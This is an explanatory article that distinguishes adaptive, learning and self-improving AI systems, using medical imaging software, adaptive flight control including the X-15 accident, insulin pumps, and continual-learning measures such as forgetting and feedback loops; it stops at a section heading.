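# Adaptive, Learning and Self-Improving AI Systems: How to Tell Them Apart and What Each Claim Requires

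## What can change in an AI system after it is built

An artificial intelligence (AI) system can keep changing after its release. The terms "adaptive", "learning" and "self-improving" have different strict meanings, though researchers, companies and regulators often use them interchangeably for such systems. An adaptive system adjusts some of its settings during use, according to a fixed rule. A learning system keeps changing what it has learned. A self-improving system makes and keeps changes that raise its measured capability, without a person choosing each change. In recursive self-improvement, the process that produces these improvements also gets better at producing them.

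Many AI systems are fixed, or locked, meaning they stay the same until someone installs a new version. A locked system is also a learned system if its maker trained it on data before freezing it. The maker may retrain it every few months, with people deciding whether to release each new version. A tester can examine a locked system once and expect that version to give the same answers to the same inputs next year, whereas a system that rewrites itself is no longer the software that was tested last year.

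### The parts of a system

Hospitals already use software that flags suspected bleeding on CT scans of the head. One such tool, Rapid SDH, notifies trained radiologists of suspected bleeding between the brain and the skull so that they can read the urgent scans first, according to a clearance document from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices.

The software is built around a model, a mathematical function that turns a scan into a score, say 0.83, for how likely a bleed is. The score depends on the model's parameters, also called weights, which are numbers, often millions of them. A training program sets the weights by running the model on scans with known diagnoses, measuring how far each score is from the right answer, shifting the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeating. *Diagnostic performance and confidence of an optimized deep-learning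 algorithm* (Tombach, Krompaß and colleagues, 2026) reports that one such tool from Siemens Healthineers was trained on about 28,000 series of head images from six clinical sites in the United States, Canada and India. Testers measure how well the trained model performs with a held-out test, which uses cases that played no part in training or in choosing between versions.

The software usually decides whether to raise an alarm by comparing the model's score with a threshold, for example by flagging every scan that scores above 0.5. Lowering the threshold increases sensitivity, the share of real bleeds that the software flags, but it also causes more false alarms, which reduces specificity, the share of bleed-free scans that it leaves alone. *Examining Deployment and Refinement of the VIOLA-AI Intracranial Hemorrhage Model* (Liu, Nesvold and colleagues, 2025) reports that at Oslo University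 Hospital, the model missed some bleeds because the suspicious regions its weights had picked out scored below the 0.5 threshold.

Some systems also keep a memory, which is a set of records that the software looks up later, such as a note that a bright spot on a returning patient's scan is an old calcification and not blood. The surrounding software fetches scans from the hospital archive, prepares the images, runs the model and sends the answer back. Any of these parts can change while the others stay the same.

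Running a model does not change its weights unless someone has built a mechanism that alters them in use. The FDA's glossary of digital health terms defines a locked model as one that gives the same output each time for the same input and does not change with use. Frozen weights alone do not meet that definition, because a system with a growing memory can later give a different output for the same input.

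### Drift

A system can also perform worse, or occasionally better, when nothing inside it has changed, because the world has changed since the training data were collected. This is called drift. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) reports how an expert group at the UK medicines regulator classifies drift by what has changed. Here, X stands for the inputs and y for the outcome that the model predicts.

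- In covariate drift the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes. A new scanner produces brighter images.
- In target drift the distribution of outcomes, P(y), changes. The hospital opens a trauma unit, and bleeds become more common.
- In concept drift the relation between them, P(y|X), changes. New guidelines alter what radiologists count as a bleed.

In the group's example from breast screening, a software update to the mammography equipment slightly altered the images, and the share of women whom an AI system would have recalled for further tests tripled, even though the AI had not changed. That drift was abrupt, but changes in a population's age or health may take five to ten years to show. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (2025), on a risk score at the US Veterans Health Administration, found relatively minor drift between 2016 and 2019.

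Moving software from one hospital to another raises the same problem as the passage of time. In the Oslo study, 154 of 2,167 patients (about 7%) had a bleed, while the figure was 10.6% in Tombach and colleagues' scans from Würzburg. If the same tool had a sensitivity and a specificity of 90% in both places, about 41% of its alarms would be correct in Oslo and 52% in Würzburg.

Resetting the threshold can sometimes fix a system that performs poorly on new data. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran Google's mammography system silently at two London screening services, with a threshold based on data from 2016. On women screened in 2023, it would have recalled 11.3% at one service and 12.3% at the other, well above target. After about two weeks the team raised the threshold, and the rates fell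 to 6.7% and 10%. Part of the drop may reflect which women attended, since human readers' recall rates also shifted over those weeks. The model still ranked cancers above healthy cases as well as before, scoring 0.98 on both the old and new data on the usual measure of ranking, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The problem was therefore the threshold rather than the model's weights.

Hospitals may not notice drift. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) write in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* that radiology tools commonly go unmonitored after deployment.

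### Five versions of one product

Drift gives makers a reason to let a system change after release, and they can do it in quite different ways. Five hypothetical versions of the head-scan software illustrate these differences.

**Version A** is frozen. Weights, threshold and surrounding software stay as shipped.

**Version B** uses a fixed formula to adjust its alarm threshold to each hospital, but its weights don't change. At the end of each month, it sorts the month's scores and sets the threshold so that 12% of those scans would have raised an alarm.

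The maker of **Version C** retrains it each quarter on new scans. Staff test each retrained model and decide whether to release it. Between releases, a hospital running Version C has a locked system.

**Version D** updates its own weights without anyone approving the individual updates. When a radiologist confirms or rules out a bleed, the software compares that diagnosis with its score and adjusts the weights to reduce the error.

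**Version E** does what D does and also changes its own methods for selecting data and training. For example, after missing several thin bleeds along the skull, it might write a new rule for choosing practice scans and use that rule for later updates.

### Learner and improver

D and E both change their own weights, so a list of altered parts will not bring out the difference between them. A distinction from robotics does. Han, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, a survey from October 2026, split a system into a learner, x, and an improver, φ. The learner does the task. It comprises the weights, memory, skills or control rules that produce the answer. The improver changes the learner: it selects data, judges results, makes updates and decides which to keep. Two equations describe a round of change, with t as the number of the round and D(t) as the experience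 available in it:

x(t+1) = U(x(t), D(t)), under improver φ(t)

φ(t+1) = R(φ(t), x(t), D(t))

The first line applies the update operation U to the current learner and the new experience, as the current improver specifies, to produce the next learner. In version D, the experience is a batch of scans with confirmed diagnoses, and the next learner is the same network with slightly different weights. The second line applies a revision operation R to the current improver, the learner and the experience to produce the next improver.

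In ordinary learning, the second line leaves φ unchanged, so φ(t+1) = φ(t). The learner may change many times, but the same procedure makes every change. Version D works this way no matter how long it runs. In version E, the misses in round 1 lead to a new selection rule, so φ(2) differs from φ(1), and φ(2) then produces the weights of round 3. Han and colleagues locate the recursive connection in this step, where the revised improver governs later updates.

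The difference between the two cases is subtler than it looks. Suppose D's original program already contained the instruction "train twice on every missed bleed". After a bad month, the mix of practice scans would change a good deal, but only because D had applied the same rule to new data; φ would stay the same. E differs because its software has replaced the rule.

Han and colleagues assign each part of a system to the learner or the improver according to how it is used. A component that estimates how uncertain a scan is belongs to the learner when it helps decide whether to alert the radiologist, and to the improver when it selects scans for training. The same component can do both, so the parts can't be sorted by what they are made of.

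The scope of the word "improver" varies across this literature. In *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026) distinguish three levels where Han and colleagues use two symbols. They call the rules for collecting data, judging it and making updates the learning procedure, and reserve "improver" for whatever revises that procedure, which may be a person, a fixed rule, a search process or a learned component. Their learning procedure is roughly Han and colleagues' φ, and their improver is closer to R. From here on, "improver" has Han and colleagues' wider meaning. Other surveys draw the main boundary in much the same place. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) bases it on whether a retained change alters how the next improvement comes about. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026) makes the same split but uses "RSI" (recursive self-improvement)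 inconsistently, applying it to the whole improvement loop in a figure but only to the strict form in the text.

### Four questions

The equations distinguish E from the others but not B from D, since both change something in the learner while the improver stays the same. Classifying a system requires answering four questions. Three concern the mechanism: what changes, how long the change lasts, and who decides to keep it. The fourth is whether performance rises.

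| Version | What changes | How long it lasts | Who or what decides to keep it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Nothing | – | – |
| B | One number, the threshold | Until the next monthly calculation | A fixed formula |
| C | The weights, at each release | Until the next release | The maker's staff |
| D | The weights, in use | Until later updates overwrite it | The software, by a fixed procedure |
| E | The weights and the training procedure | Until the software revises it again | The software, by a procedure that can itself change |

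B and D differ in *what changes*. B moves a cut-off and leaves everything the model learned in training untouched, while D changes the learned part, so B is adaptive and D is a learning system. Other writers draw the line elsewhere. The FDA's glossary, for example, gives "adaptive model" as a synonym for continual learning, which would cover D.

Describing *how long it lasts* requires stating the reset boundary, the point at which temporary changes disappear. If the software corrects for one patient's tilted head and drops the correction before the next scan, it has adjusted to that case without retaining anything. If D's new weights had been erased every midnight, D would have started each morning as version A.

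C and D differ in *who decides*. Both may use the same training method on the same scans, but in C a person can look at a candidate and refuse it. Luo and colleagues distinguish automation, which concerns who makes a decision, from learning, which concerns whether experience changes it. A process that requires human approval can therefore still be learning, but the product has not improved itself. If C's engineers become better at their work each quarter, that skill belongs to them rather than to the product.

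### Mechanism and result

Design documents or a log of changes can establish that a system is adaptive, because the term describes a mechanism. No description of the mechanism can establish that the system is improving, because that is a claim about results. It requires measuring performance on comparable cases before and after the changes.

A system can change without improving. Version B's formula always flags 12% of scans, so if a hospital's bleeding rate rises to 15%, the software must miss at least one bleed in five. If the rate falls to 4%, at least two thirds of its alarms are false. In both cases, B is still adapting as designed. Similarly, D may learn from mistaken diagnoses and get worse, and E may write itself a poor selection rule. Han and colleagues therefore treat the revision of a process and the benefit of that revision as separate observations. To show that E's new improver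 is better than the old one, a tester would have to start both from the same learner with the same budget, which is known as a swap test.

Even a clean before-and-after comparison may not settle whether a system has improved, because it can get better on one measure and worse on another. Tombach and colleagues ran an early and a later prototype of the Siemens software on the same 996 head scans, 103 of which showed a bleed. The later prototype found 91 of the bleeds, compared with 80 for the early one. But it also raised 44 false alarms instead of 22, so its overall accuracy fell slightly, from 95.5% to 94.4%. Whether a hospital would call this an improvement depends on whether it worries more about missing bleeds or about overloading its radiologists with alerts.

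The choice of test cases matters too. The Oslo model is a real system similar to version C. Its developers retrained it in planned rounds, partly on corrections by radiologists. Between the second and third versions they added 40 newly corrected cases, and sensitivity on patients from the study period rose from 83.1% to 90.3%, or 11 more bleeds detected out of 154. This is encouraging, with reservations. The 154 bleeds match the total confirmed in the whole three-month study, and the 40 training cases came from the same platform during live evaluation, so some patients may have been in both sets. The 150 bleed-free test scans were ones that had tended to fool earlier versions, which favours the later ones. The team also used its separate reserved set to choose which version to deploy, so that set was not strictly held out.

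People also mistakenly infer from a better result that a system has adapted. Abed, Hergan and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence for Detecting Pulmonary Embolisms via CT*, tested a commercial tool for finding blood clots in the lungs at a Salzburg hospital in autumn 2021 and again in April 2022. Sensitivity rose from 84.6% to 90.9%, which they took as a sign of "ongoing adaptation". But the two samples contained only 13 and 12 scans with clots, so a single scan shifts the figure by about eight points, more than the whole rise. Even a reliable gain would not have shown that the tool adapted, because the maker could have installed a new version or the second batch of scans could have been easier, and either would look the same to the hospital.

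## Adaptive systems: parameters adjusted by a fixed rule

Version B of the head-scan software, which resets its alarm threshold each month by a fixed formula, resembles machines that control engineers have built since the 1950s. These engineers study how to make a physical system, such as an aircraft or a chemical factory, behave as its operator wants. They call the system the plant and the device that steers it the controller.

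According to *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021), Drenick and Shahbender in 1957 defined an adaptive control system as one that monitors its own performance and adjusts its parameters to improve it. Rival definitions soon followed, differing over what had to adapt, in response to what, how fast and from whose point of view. Bellman and Kalaba, for instance, reserved "adaptive" for problems in which the designer knows very little about the plant, or even about the statistics of its random inputs. Later usage is more settled. In their lecture slides *Adaptive Control*, Bernhardsson and Åström distinguish tuning, which adjusts a controller on demand, from adaptation, which adjusts it continuously. They define learning in dictionary terms, as acquiring knowledge or skill by study, instruction or experience, which leaves open whether an adaptive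 controller learns.

### Feedback, schedules and adaptation

Almost every controller changes its output constantly, and this alone does not make it adaptive. For example, an autopilot that keeps an aircraft's nose steady measures how fast the nose is pitching and multiplies that rate by a number called the gain to set how far the tail surfaces move. With a gain of 0.4, a pitch rate of 5 degrees per second produces 2 degrees of tail movement. This is ordinary feedback because the gain stays at 0.4 while the tail moves.

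A single gain causes problems when conditions vary, because the tail has far more effect in thick air than in thin air. One option is robust control, which means looking for one control law that works tolerably everywhere. Another is gain scheduling, where the controller measures something that varies with the conditions, such as air pressure, and looks up the gain in a table prepared beforehand. A gain-scheduled autopilot adjusts a parameter by a fixed rule, so it is adaptive in the broad sense used here. Bernhardsson and Åström list it separately from adaptive control. The distinction is useful because the table takes no account of results, so if a bird strike bends the tail, the autopilot goes on using the gains for an undamaged aircraft.

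Adaptive control in the narrower sense sets the gain from the plant's actual behaviour. A self-tuning regulator, which Karl Åström and his co-workers developed in the 1970s, estimates the plant's parameters from recent inputs and outputs, then controls the plant as though the estimates were correct. Model-reference adaptive control starts with a formula for how the aircraft should respond to the stick, and adjusts the controller to reduce the difference between that response and the actual one. The MIT rule, an early version from 1958, moves each parameter in the direction that reduces the error, much as training adjusts a model's weights.

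Version B is an awkward fit for the 1957 definition, because its formula never checks whether the alarms are right.

### A worked example

The simplest plant multiplies its input u by an unknown constant θ, so that its output is y = θu. Suppose that θ is 2, that the controller's first estimate of it, written θ̂, is 1, and that the input stays at 1. In each round the controller predicts the output as θ̂u, subtracts the prediction from the measured output to get the error e, and corrects its estimate:

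θ̂(new) = θ̂ + γeu

The constant γ sets the size of the correction. Two choices of γ give very different results.

| Round | Estimate, γ = 0.5 | Error, γ = 0.5 | Estimate, γ = 2.5 | Error, γ = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 | −1.5 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 2.25 |
| 4 | 1.875 | 0.125 | 5.375 | −3.375 |

When γ is 0.5, each update halves the error in the estimate, but when γ is 2.5, each update overshoots by more than the last and the loop diverges.

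Nobody has to run the system to find this out. Substituting the rule into the definition of the error gives

e(new) = (1 − γu²)e

so the error shrinks whenever γu² lies between 0 and 2. The unknown θ has dropped out of the formula. A designer can therefore guarantee convergence for every possible value of θ before the controller meets a real plant, and the guarantee lasts because the rule stays the same. If the software could rewrite its own rule, as version E can, the calculation would hold only until the first rewrite.

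The formula also shows that a larger input can make the error grow. If the input rises to 3, each round multiplies the error by −3.5, even when γ = 0.5. Engineers avoid this by dividing the correction by 1 + u², which makes the multiplier 0.55 in this example. Annaswamy and Fradkov give a theorem that guarantees stability for a controller with this scaling for any γ between 0 and 2, if several conditions hold.

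### What the proofs assume

The theorem requires the engineer to know in advance how many past inputs and outputs affect the plant's next output, how long an input takes to act, and whether a larger input pushes the output up or down. The plant must also be one that the controller can hold on target without ever-growing inputs. The simplest version of the theorem assumes no noise.

The worked example shows why the delay matters. With γ at 1.5 and no delay, the errors run 1, −0.5, 0.25 and shrink toward zero. If each correction instead uses the error from the round before, with no correction in the first round, the errors run 1, 1, −0.5, −2, −1.25, 1.75, 3.625 and keep growing. The MIT rule can become unstable in the same way when the parameters respond too late to the measured error. In the 1960s and 1970s, researchers turned to a method named after the mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov, which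 involves finding a quantity, comparable to energy, that the system can never increase. In the example with γ at 0.5 and no delay, the squared gap between θ̂ and θ is such a quantity, and it falls to a quarter of its value every round.

A controller can be stable even if its parameter estimates are wrong. For example, suppose a plant has two inputs and the output y = au₁ + bu₂, where a is 2 and b is 1. If both inputs stay at 1, the output is 3. A controller that starts with both estimates at 1 predicts 2, and with γ at 0.5 it raises each estimate to 1.5. Its prediction is now correct, but both estimates are wrong. The controller won't correct them until the inputs vary independently, and if the second input drops to 0, it will predict 1.5 when the true output is 2. Engineers call inputs "persistently exciting" if they vary enough to determine every parameter. Annaswamy and Fradkov use "learning"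 only when the estimates converge to the true values, so a controller can adapt successfully for years without learning in their sense.

Wrong estimates become dangerous when something disturbs the plant. If the inputs carry too little information, a disturbance can make the estimates drift, sometimes without limit. In a related failure called bursting, the plant's output stays on target while the estimates drift towards values that make the loop unstable, and then the output suddenly starts to swing. The swings supply the missing information, so the estimates readjust and the output settles, possibly with a new set of wrong estimates. Engineers guard against drift by confining the parameters to a fixed range, adding a term that pulls them back, or making the inputs vary more.

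### The third X-15

The best-known failure of an adaptive controller predates most of these safeguards and involved the X-15, a rocket plane that the US Air Force and NASA flew from 1959 to 1968. The X-15 could climb above 350,000 feet, where its tail had almost no air to push against, and return through thick air within minutes. The third of the three aircraft carried an adaptive controller, the Honeywell MH-96.

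NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes the MH-96 controller, which adjusted three gains, one each for pitch, roll and yaw. Each gain set how many degrees a control surface moved for every degree per second of rotation. The controller raised a gain until the control loop began to oscillate at the edge of instability, and was designed to hold it there. A filter picked out the oscillation at its characteristic frequency, a circuit compared its strength with a fixed reference, and a motor lowered the gain if the oscillation was too strong and raised it if it was too weak. The gains therefore rose in thin air and fell in thick air without the system having to measure the air.

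In 65 flights, the MH-96 had only two persistent failures that affected its performance. It was clearly better than the fixed-gain systems on the other two aircraft in thin air and during re-entry, when it damped out most oscillations before the air thickened. In other phases of flight, pilots rated the two designs similarly. In NASA simulations of X-15s too unstable for a pilot to fly unaided, the MH-96 still gave acceptable handling.

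The design assumed that trembling at one frequency reliably indicated excess gain. Turbulence, electrical noise and the pilot's own stick movements contain the same frequency, and they often drove the gain too low. Large, slow signals saturated the electronics and hid the trembling, so the gain climbed too high. On two flights, saturation left the aircraft briefly uncontrollable in roll.

On 15 November 1967, both errors occurred in a single flight. About a minute after launch, a motor in a wing-tip experiment began to arc and sent electrical noise through the aircraft. According to Barshi, Statler and Orr in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, managers had not required anyone to test such equipment under flight conditions. The noise repeatedly lowered the gains. Thompson and Welsh explain in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems* that low gains would have mattered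 little in the atmosphere. But the X-15's average gain also determined when the small rockets that steered it in near-vacuum switched on. The low gains kept those rockets off for most of the arc above the atmosphere, and no cockpit light showed the pilot, Major Michael Adams, that they were off.

Adams eventually switched to a separate manual control for the rockets. He then apparently misread an attitude display that had two modes, and steered the nose further off course. The automatic rockets would have resisted this turn if they had been on. At 240,000 feet the aircraft was flying sideways and entered a spin. Half a minute before Adams reported the spin, ground controllers told him he was in "real good shape", although they had seen the data turn erratic and had heard him report malfunctions.

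The aircraft came out of the spin at about 120,000 feet with its gains at maximum, because the violent motion and the pilot's large commands had masked the trembling. The pitch gain should have fallen as the air thickened, but it didn't, and the tail surfaces began to swing back and forth at their top speed of 26 degrees per second. Those surfaces also controlled roll, so Adams lost control of both pitch and roll. The aircraft started to break up 17 seconds later, and he died.

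Accounts of the cause differ. Edwards Air Force Base's photo caption *X-15 in flight* attributes the accident to the adaptive controller alone. Thompson and Welsh did not, because faster actuators or separate surfaces for pitch and roll would have prevented the final oscillation. But they did not clear the controller, because in theory its adaptive feature should have worked despite such compromises. Barshi and colleagues conclude that the arcing set off the accident and the oscillation destroyed the aircraft. They add that Adams forgot to disengage the MH-96 when he switched to manual control, and that the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had aborted it.

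The caption leaves out too much. The controller contributed at the start, by leaving the rockets off, and again at the end, but the accident also depended on an untested experiment, an ambiguous display and a ground team that did not act on the warnings. The MH-96's rule never changed, and the system worked as its makers had designed it, but they had not considered this combination of events. Because the rule was fixed, researchers could study the failure afterwards. In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky reproduced the anomalous behaviour using a detailed model of the MH-96.

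### Automated insulin delivery

Adaptive controllers now run in devices that people wear. People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. Many wear a glucose sensor and an insulin pump, with a controller linking the two. In Insulet's Omnipod 5, the pump is a patch called a Pod that the user replaces about every three days.

The Omnipod 5 adjusts insulin delivery on two timescales. Every five minutes, it predicts the user's glucose an hour ahead and raises, lowers or pauses the insulin, which is feedback. At each Pod change, it also recalculates the user's adaptive basal rate, the baseline for background insulin, from a weighted average of their total daily insulin. *Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes* reports that the last four or five Pods, roughly two weeks of use, count most. *The use of automated insulin delivery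 around physical activity and exercise* describes a shorter period of six days. *First Outpatient Evaluation of a Tubeless Automated Insulin Delivery System* reports that adaptation generally settles after two or three Pod changes.

A weighted average of this kind can work like the rule in the worked example. If, for example, the newest Pod gets a weight of 0.3 and a patient's insulin use rises from 40 to 50 units a day, the estimate moves to 43, then 45.1, then 46.6, as it would with γ at 0.3 and an input of 1. A real pump is harder to analyse because the estimate influences the data: the average is based on the insulin the patient received, and the system set part of that amount. A patient who needed extra insulin during a week of flu could start the next week with a baseline that is too high, and the five-minute feedback would have to compensate.

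Fixed bounds limit the effect of such errors. The system can deliver at most four times the adaptive basal rate, and the algorithm is more tightly constrained until the second Pod. The user or clinician sets the target between 110 and 150 mg/dL. *Use of Automated Insulin Delivery in Pregnancies Complicated by Type 1 Diabetes* notes further restrictions on how high the adaptation can go. If the sensor signal is lost for more than 20 minutes, the pump can fall back on the adaptive rate or the manually programmed rate, whichever is lower.

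In the United States, these controllers belong to class II, the middle of the FDA's three risk classes for medical devices. *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (FDA, 2022) requires makers to provide clinical data that represent the intended patients and a study showing that users can operate the device safely. Makers must also show that treatment stays safe when the sensor or pump loses contact, and that the controller handles data outside the specified bounds. The label must warn against use in children unless evidence shows that the device is safe for them. FDA (2025) cleared a version of the Omnipod 5 algorithm under this regulation on 3 December 2025.

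None of these requirements mentions adaptation or learning. FDA product listings show that the same regulation covers simpler controllers that only suspend and resume insulin. The controller must log its commands, malfunctions, alarms and lost connections, but it does not have to record changes in the patient's baseline. An investigator might therefore find all the doses in the log but not the baseline updates that led to them.

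### Whether an insulin controller learns

The Omnipod 5 is described in the outpatient trial as a system that "learns and adapts", and there is a reasonable case for "learns". The device keeps information from past use, even when the Pod is changed, and uses it to adjust later doses. Two people who start with identical settings will end up with different baselines because their bodies have needed different amounts of insulin. Most people would say that a nurse who adjusted doses in this way had learned something about the patient.

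The case against calling this learning is that the device can estimate only one kind of thing. Its designers decided in advance that a baseline rate would vary, what data would set it and how much weight each Pod would carry. A patient who plays football every Tuesday might need less insulin that night, but an average of total daily insulin cannot represent that pattern, however long the patient uses the device. Annaswamy and Fradkov's narrower test, whether an estimate converges to a true value, does not clearly support calling it learning either, because a patient's insulin needs keep changing.

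Legal terms don't settle where the boundary falls, since the FDA lets "adaptive" cover continual learning and the EU's AI Act has its own term, "adaptiveness". The Omnipod 5 is an adaptive system under the definitions used here, though the boundary is partly a matter of degree, because version D also follows a fixed update rule. The two differ in what the rule can change. A reviewer can work out the lowest and highest baseline the Omnipod 5 could reach and test the controller at both. Version D's rule changes perhaps millions of weights, and no reviewer can test all their combinations. Stability is also harder to prove. Annaswamy and Fradkov found that most stability proofs for neural network controllers let only the outermost layer of weights change, and that very few cover networks whose inner layers also change.

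## Learned systems and systems that keep learning

Annaswamy and Fradkov look for estimates that reach the true values, but most computer scientists judge learning by whether a program gets better at its task. That test comes from Tom Mitchell's 1997 textbook *Machine Learning*. In the version quoted in Imperial College London's *Definitions of Machine Learning*, a program learns from experience E, for a class of tasks T and a performance measure P, if its performance at T, as measured by P, improves with E. For the head-scan software, T could be spotting bleeds, E a batch of scans with confirmed diagnoses, and P the share of bleeds found at a fixed rate of false alarms.

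### Learning as success and learning as change

Under Mitchell's definition, a system learns only if its performance improves. If version D updates its weights on 500 new scans and then finds fewer bleeds, it has changed without learning anything. *Machine Learning*, a set of course notes from Louisiana State University, likewise states that it is hard to imagine a system that can learn but cannot get better at solving problems.

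Whether a system "learns" depends on the choice of measure P, as it did with the two Siemens prototypes, so the claim means little until someone names P.

Mitchell's definition is also too broad to distinguish a learned system from one that is still learning. The simple controller whose error halved every round satisfies it, and so does a model that engineers trained once and froze, because Mitchell did not specify when the experience has to occur.

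Engineers and regulators often use "learning" more loosely, for any update from data, whether or not it helps. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) warns that "learning AI" may change in ways that worsen its performance, which would be a contradiction under Mitchell's definition. "Learning system" has the looser meaning here too, because a regulator has to know whether software will change in service long before anyone can know whether the changes will be good.

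### Offline, online and continual

In offline training, the maker collects the data, runs the training program over it, usually many times, and then stops. In online updating, which version D uses, the software adjusts its weights as each new case or small batch arrives.

Researchers use the term "continual learning" for the aim of acquiring new skills from changing data without losing the old ones, whether or not the learning continues after release. A laboratory can pursue that aim offline, for instance by training a model on adults' scans, then on children's, and releasing it with its parameters fixed. A research paper on continual learning may therefore describe a product that never changes in use.

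The FAA avoids the term "online" because readers may take it to mean learning while connected to the internet.

### One update and what it can erase

Suppose a toy version of the head-scan model checks two features of each patch on a scan. The first, x₁, is 1 if the patch is as bright as fresh blood and 0 otherwise. The second, x₂, is 1 if the patch forms a crescent against the skull and 0 otherwise. The score is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the software raises an alarm if the score is above 0.5. Every bright patch in the training data was a bleed, so training produced w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, which gave the right answer for every training patch.

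The hospital then starts to see patients with calcifications, which are bright but have no crescent. The first one scores 1, and the radiologist rules out a bleed, so the score should have been 0 and the error e is −1. Version D corrects each weight by the same kind of rule as the controller in the last section:

w(new) = w + γex

With γ at 0.5, this single update lowers w₁ from 1 to 0.5 and leaves w₂ at 0 because x₂ was 0. The calcification now scores 0.5 and no longer sets off a false alarm. But a crescent-shaped bleed, which has both features, also scores 0.5, so the software no longer detects it.

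The table follows the scores over three calcifications. In the two right-hand columns, the software also retrains on one stored bleed after each calcification.

| Calcifications seen | Calcification score, new cases only | Bleed score, new cases only | Calcification score, with stored bleeds | Bleed score, with stored bleeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
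| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.42 | 1 |

Weights of 0 and 1 would have handled both kinds of patch. The model could not have learned those weights from the new cases alone, because none of them had a crescent. Control engineers face the same problem when inputs don't vary enough, but this model had been giving the right answers beforehand.

In a real network, most weights contribute to many answers, so an update for one kind of case disturbs the answers for others. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting when the loss of earlier performance is severe. A common remedy is replay, which retrains the network on stored cases. Replay is slower, as the table shows, and it requires the maker to keep old patients' scans, which can conflict with privacy. *MLHOps* (2023), a review of how to run machine learning in healthcare, notes that makers may have to remove a patient's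 data from a model, and that retraining from scratch without those data can be slow and expensive. Other remedies penalise changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier cases, or freeze those weights and add new ones.

How much a model forgets when it learns new facts depends heavily on the training method. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues trained a language model on new facts and then retested it on general-knowledge questions. Its score fell by 89% when they updated all the weights, by 71% when they trained only a small add-on, and by 11% when they updated only the few memory slots most specific to the new facts. The model learned the new facts just as well with this last method as with the other two.

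### Measuring what a system keeps

A single score at the end would hide this kind of loss. Researchers therefore test the model on every task after every stage of training. The standard summary measures come from David Lopez-Paz and Marc'Aurelio Ranzato, who proposed them in 2017. Suppose a maker trains one model on thick bleeds, then on thin bleeds, then on children's scans, and gets these invented accuracies:

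| Tested after | Thick bleeds | Thin bleeds | Children's scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Stage 1, thick bleeds | 90% | 60% | 55% |
| Stage 2, thin bleeds | 80% | 88% | 65% |
| Stage 3, children's scans | 70% | 82% | 90% |

*Average accuracy* is the mean of the last row, about 81%.

*Backward transfer* measures how later training affected earlier skills. For each task except the last, the tester subtracts the accuracy just after that task's training stage from the final accuracy, then averages the differences. Thick bleeds give 70 − 90 = −20 and thin bleeds give 82 − 88 = −6, for a mean of −13 points. A negative figure means forgetting, while a positive one would mean that later training improved the older skills.

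*Forward transfer* measures how much earlier training helps with later tasks. The tester takes the accuracy on each later task just before the system trains on it and subtracts the untrained system's accuracy on that task. This gives 60 − 50 = 10 points for thin bleeds and 65 − 50 = 15 points for children's scans, a mean of 12.5 points.

Whether this model went on learning after stage 1 depends on Mitchell's T. If T covers all three kinds of scan, it did, because average accuracy rose from 68% to 78% and then to 81%. If T covers only thick bleeds, the model got worse at every stage. A hospital that treats mostly thick bleeds would have been better off with the first version, but could not have known this from the average.

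The measures also require keeping a fixed test set for each old task. Version D would need these test sets at every hospital, because each copy gets data from different patients and may forget different things.

### Models that change their own data

Forgetting can happen even when all the new diagnoses are correct. A deployed model can also influence the diagnoses that it later learns from.

Suppose radiologists sometimes trust a false alarm and record a bleed that isn't there. Each updated model makes fresh mistakes on 10% of bleed-free scans, and it also repeats the old mistakes that radiologists accepted. If they accept a share a of its false alarms, the false-alarm rate f changes like this:

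f(new) = 10% + a × f

If radiologists accept a fifth of the false alarms, the false-alarm rate rises from 10% to 12% and then 12.4%, and levels off at 12.5%. If they accept four fifths, it rises from 10% to 18%, 24.4% and 29.5% over the first four rounds and keeps climbing towards 50%. In that fourth round, 29.5% of bleed-free scans would set off alarms, but the hospital's own records would show only 5.9%, because the radiologists would have entered the rest as real bleeds.

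A useful warning can also make the records misleading. For example, suppose 40 of 100 patients with the same worrying signs would deteriorate without treatment. The model warns doctors about all 100, the doctors treat them, and only 10 deteriorate. A model updated on those records would learn that the signs carry a 10% risk. If it then stops warning and the doctors stop treating, the rate returns to 40%.

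*A Review of Challenges and Opportunities in Machine Learning for Health* (2018) warned that biased predictions could enter future training data in this way. It described such loops in predictive policing, where software suggests where to send officers, but reported no known cases in healthcare. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (2020), by George Adam and colleagues, gave an early demonstration for medicine, using a clinical simulation to link feedback between models and their future data to worsening performance. The same team studied the problem again in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (2022). *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect* (2024) cites both of the team's papers.

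A simulation can show that the loop is possible, but its speed depends on how often real clinicians defer to the software, as the two values of *a* illustrate. *MLHOps* warns that retraining can amplify errors and raise false positives later on, and advises makers to consider the model's complexity and choose the alarm threshold with this risk in mind. It also regards feedback from patient outcomes and clinicians' decisions as critical to improving later models, so cutting the loop would remove the information that makes updating worthwhile.

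Version C is also exposed, because the engineers who retrain it every quarter use the same records. Their advantage is that they have time to check the diagnoses before the next release.

### Why aviation regulators separate the two

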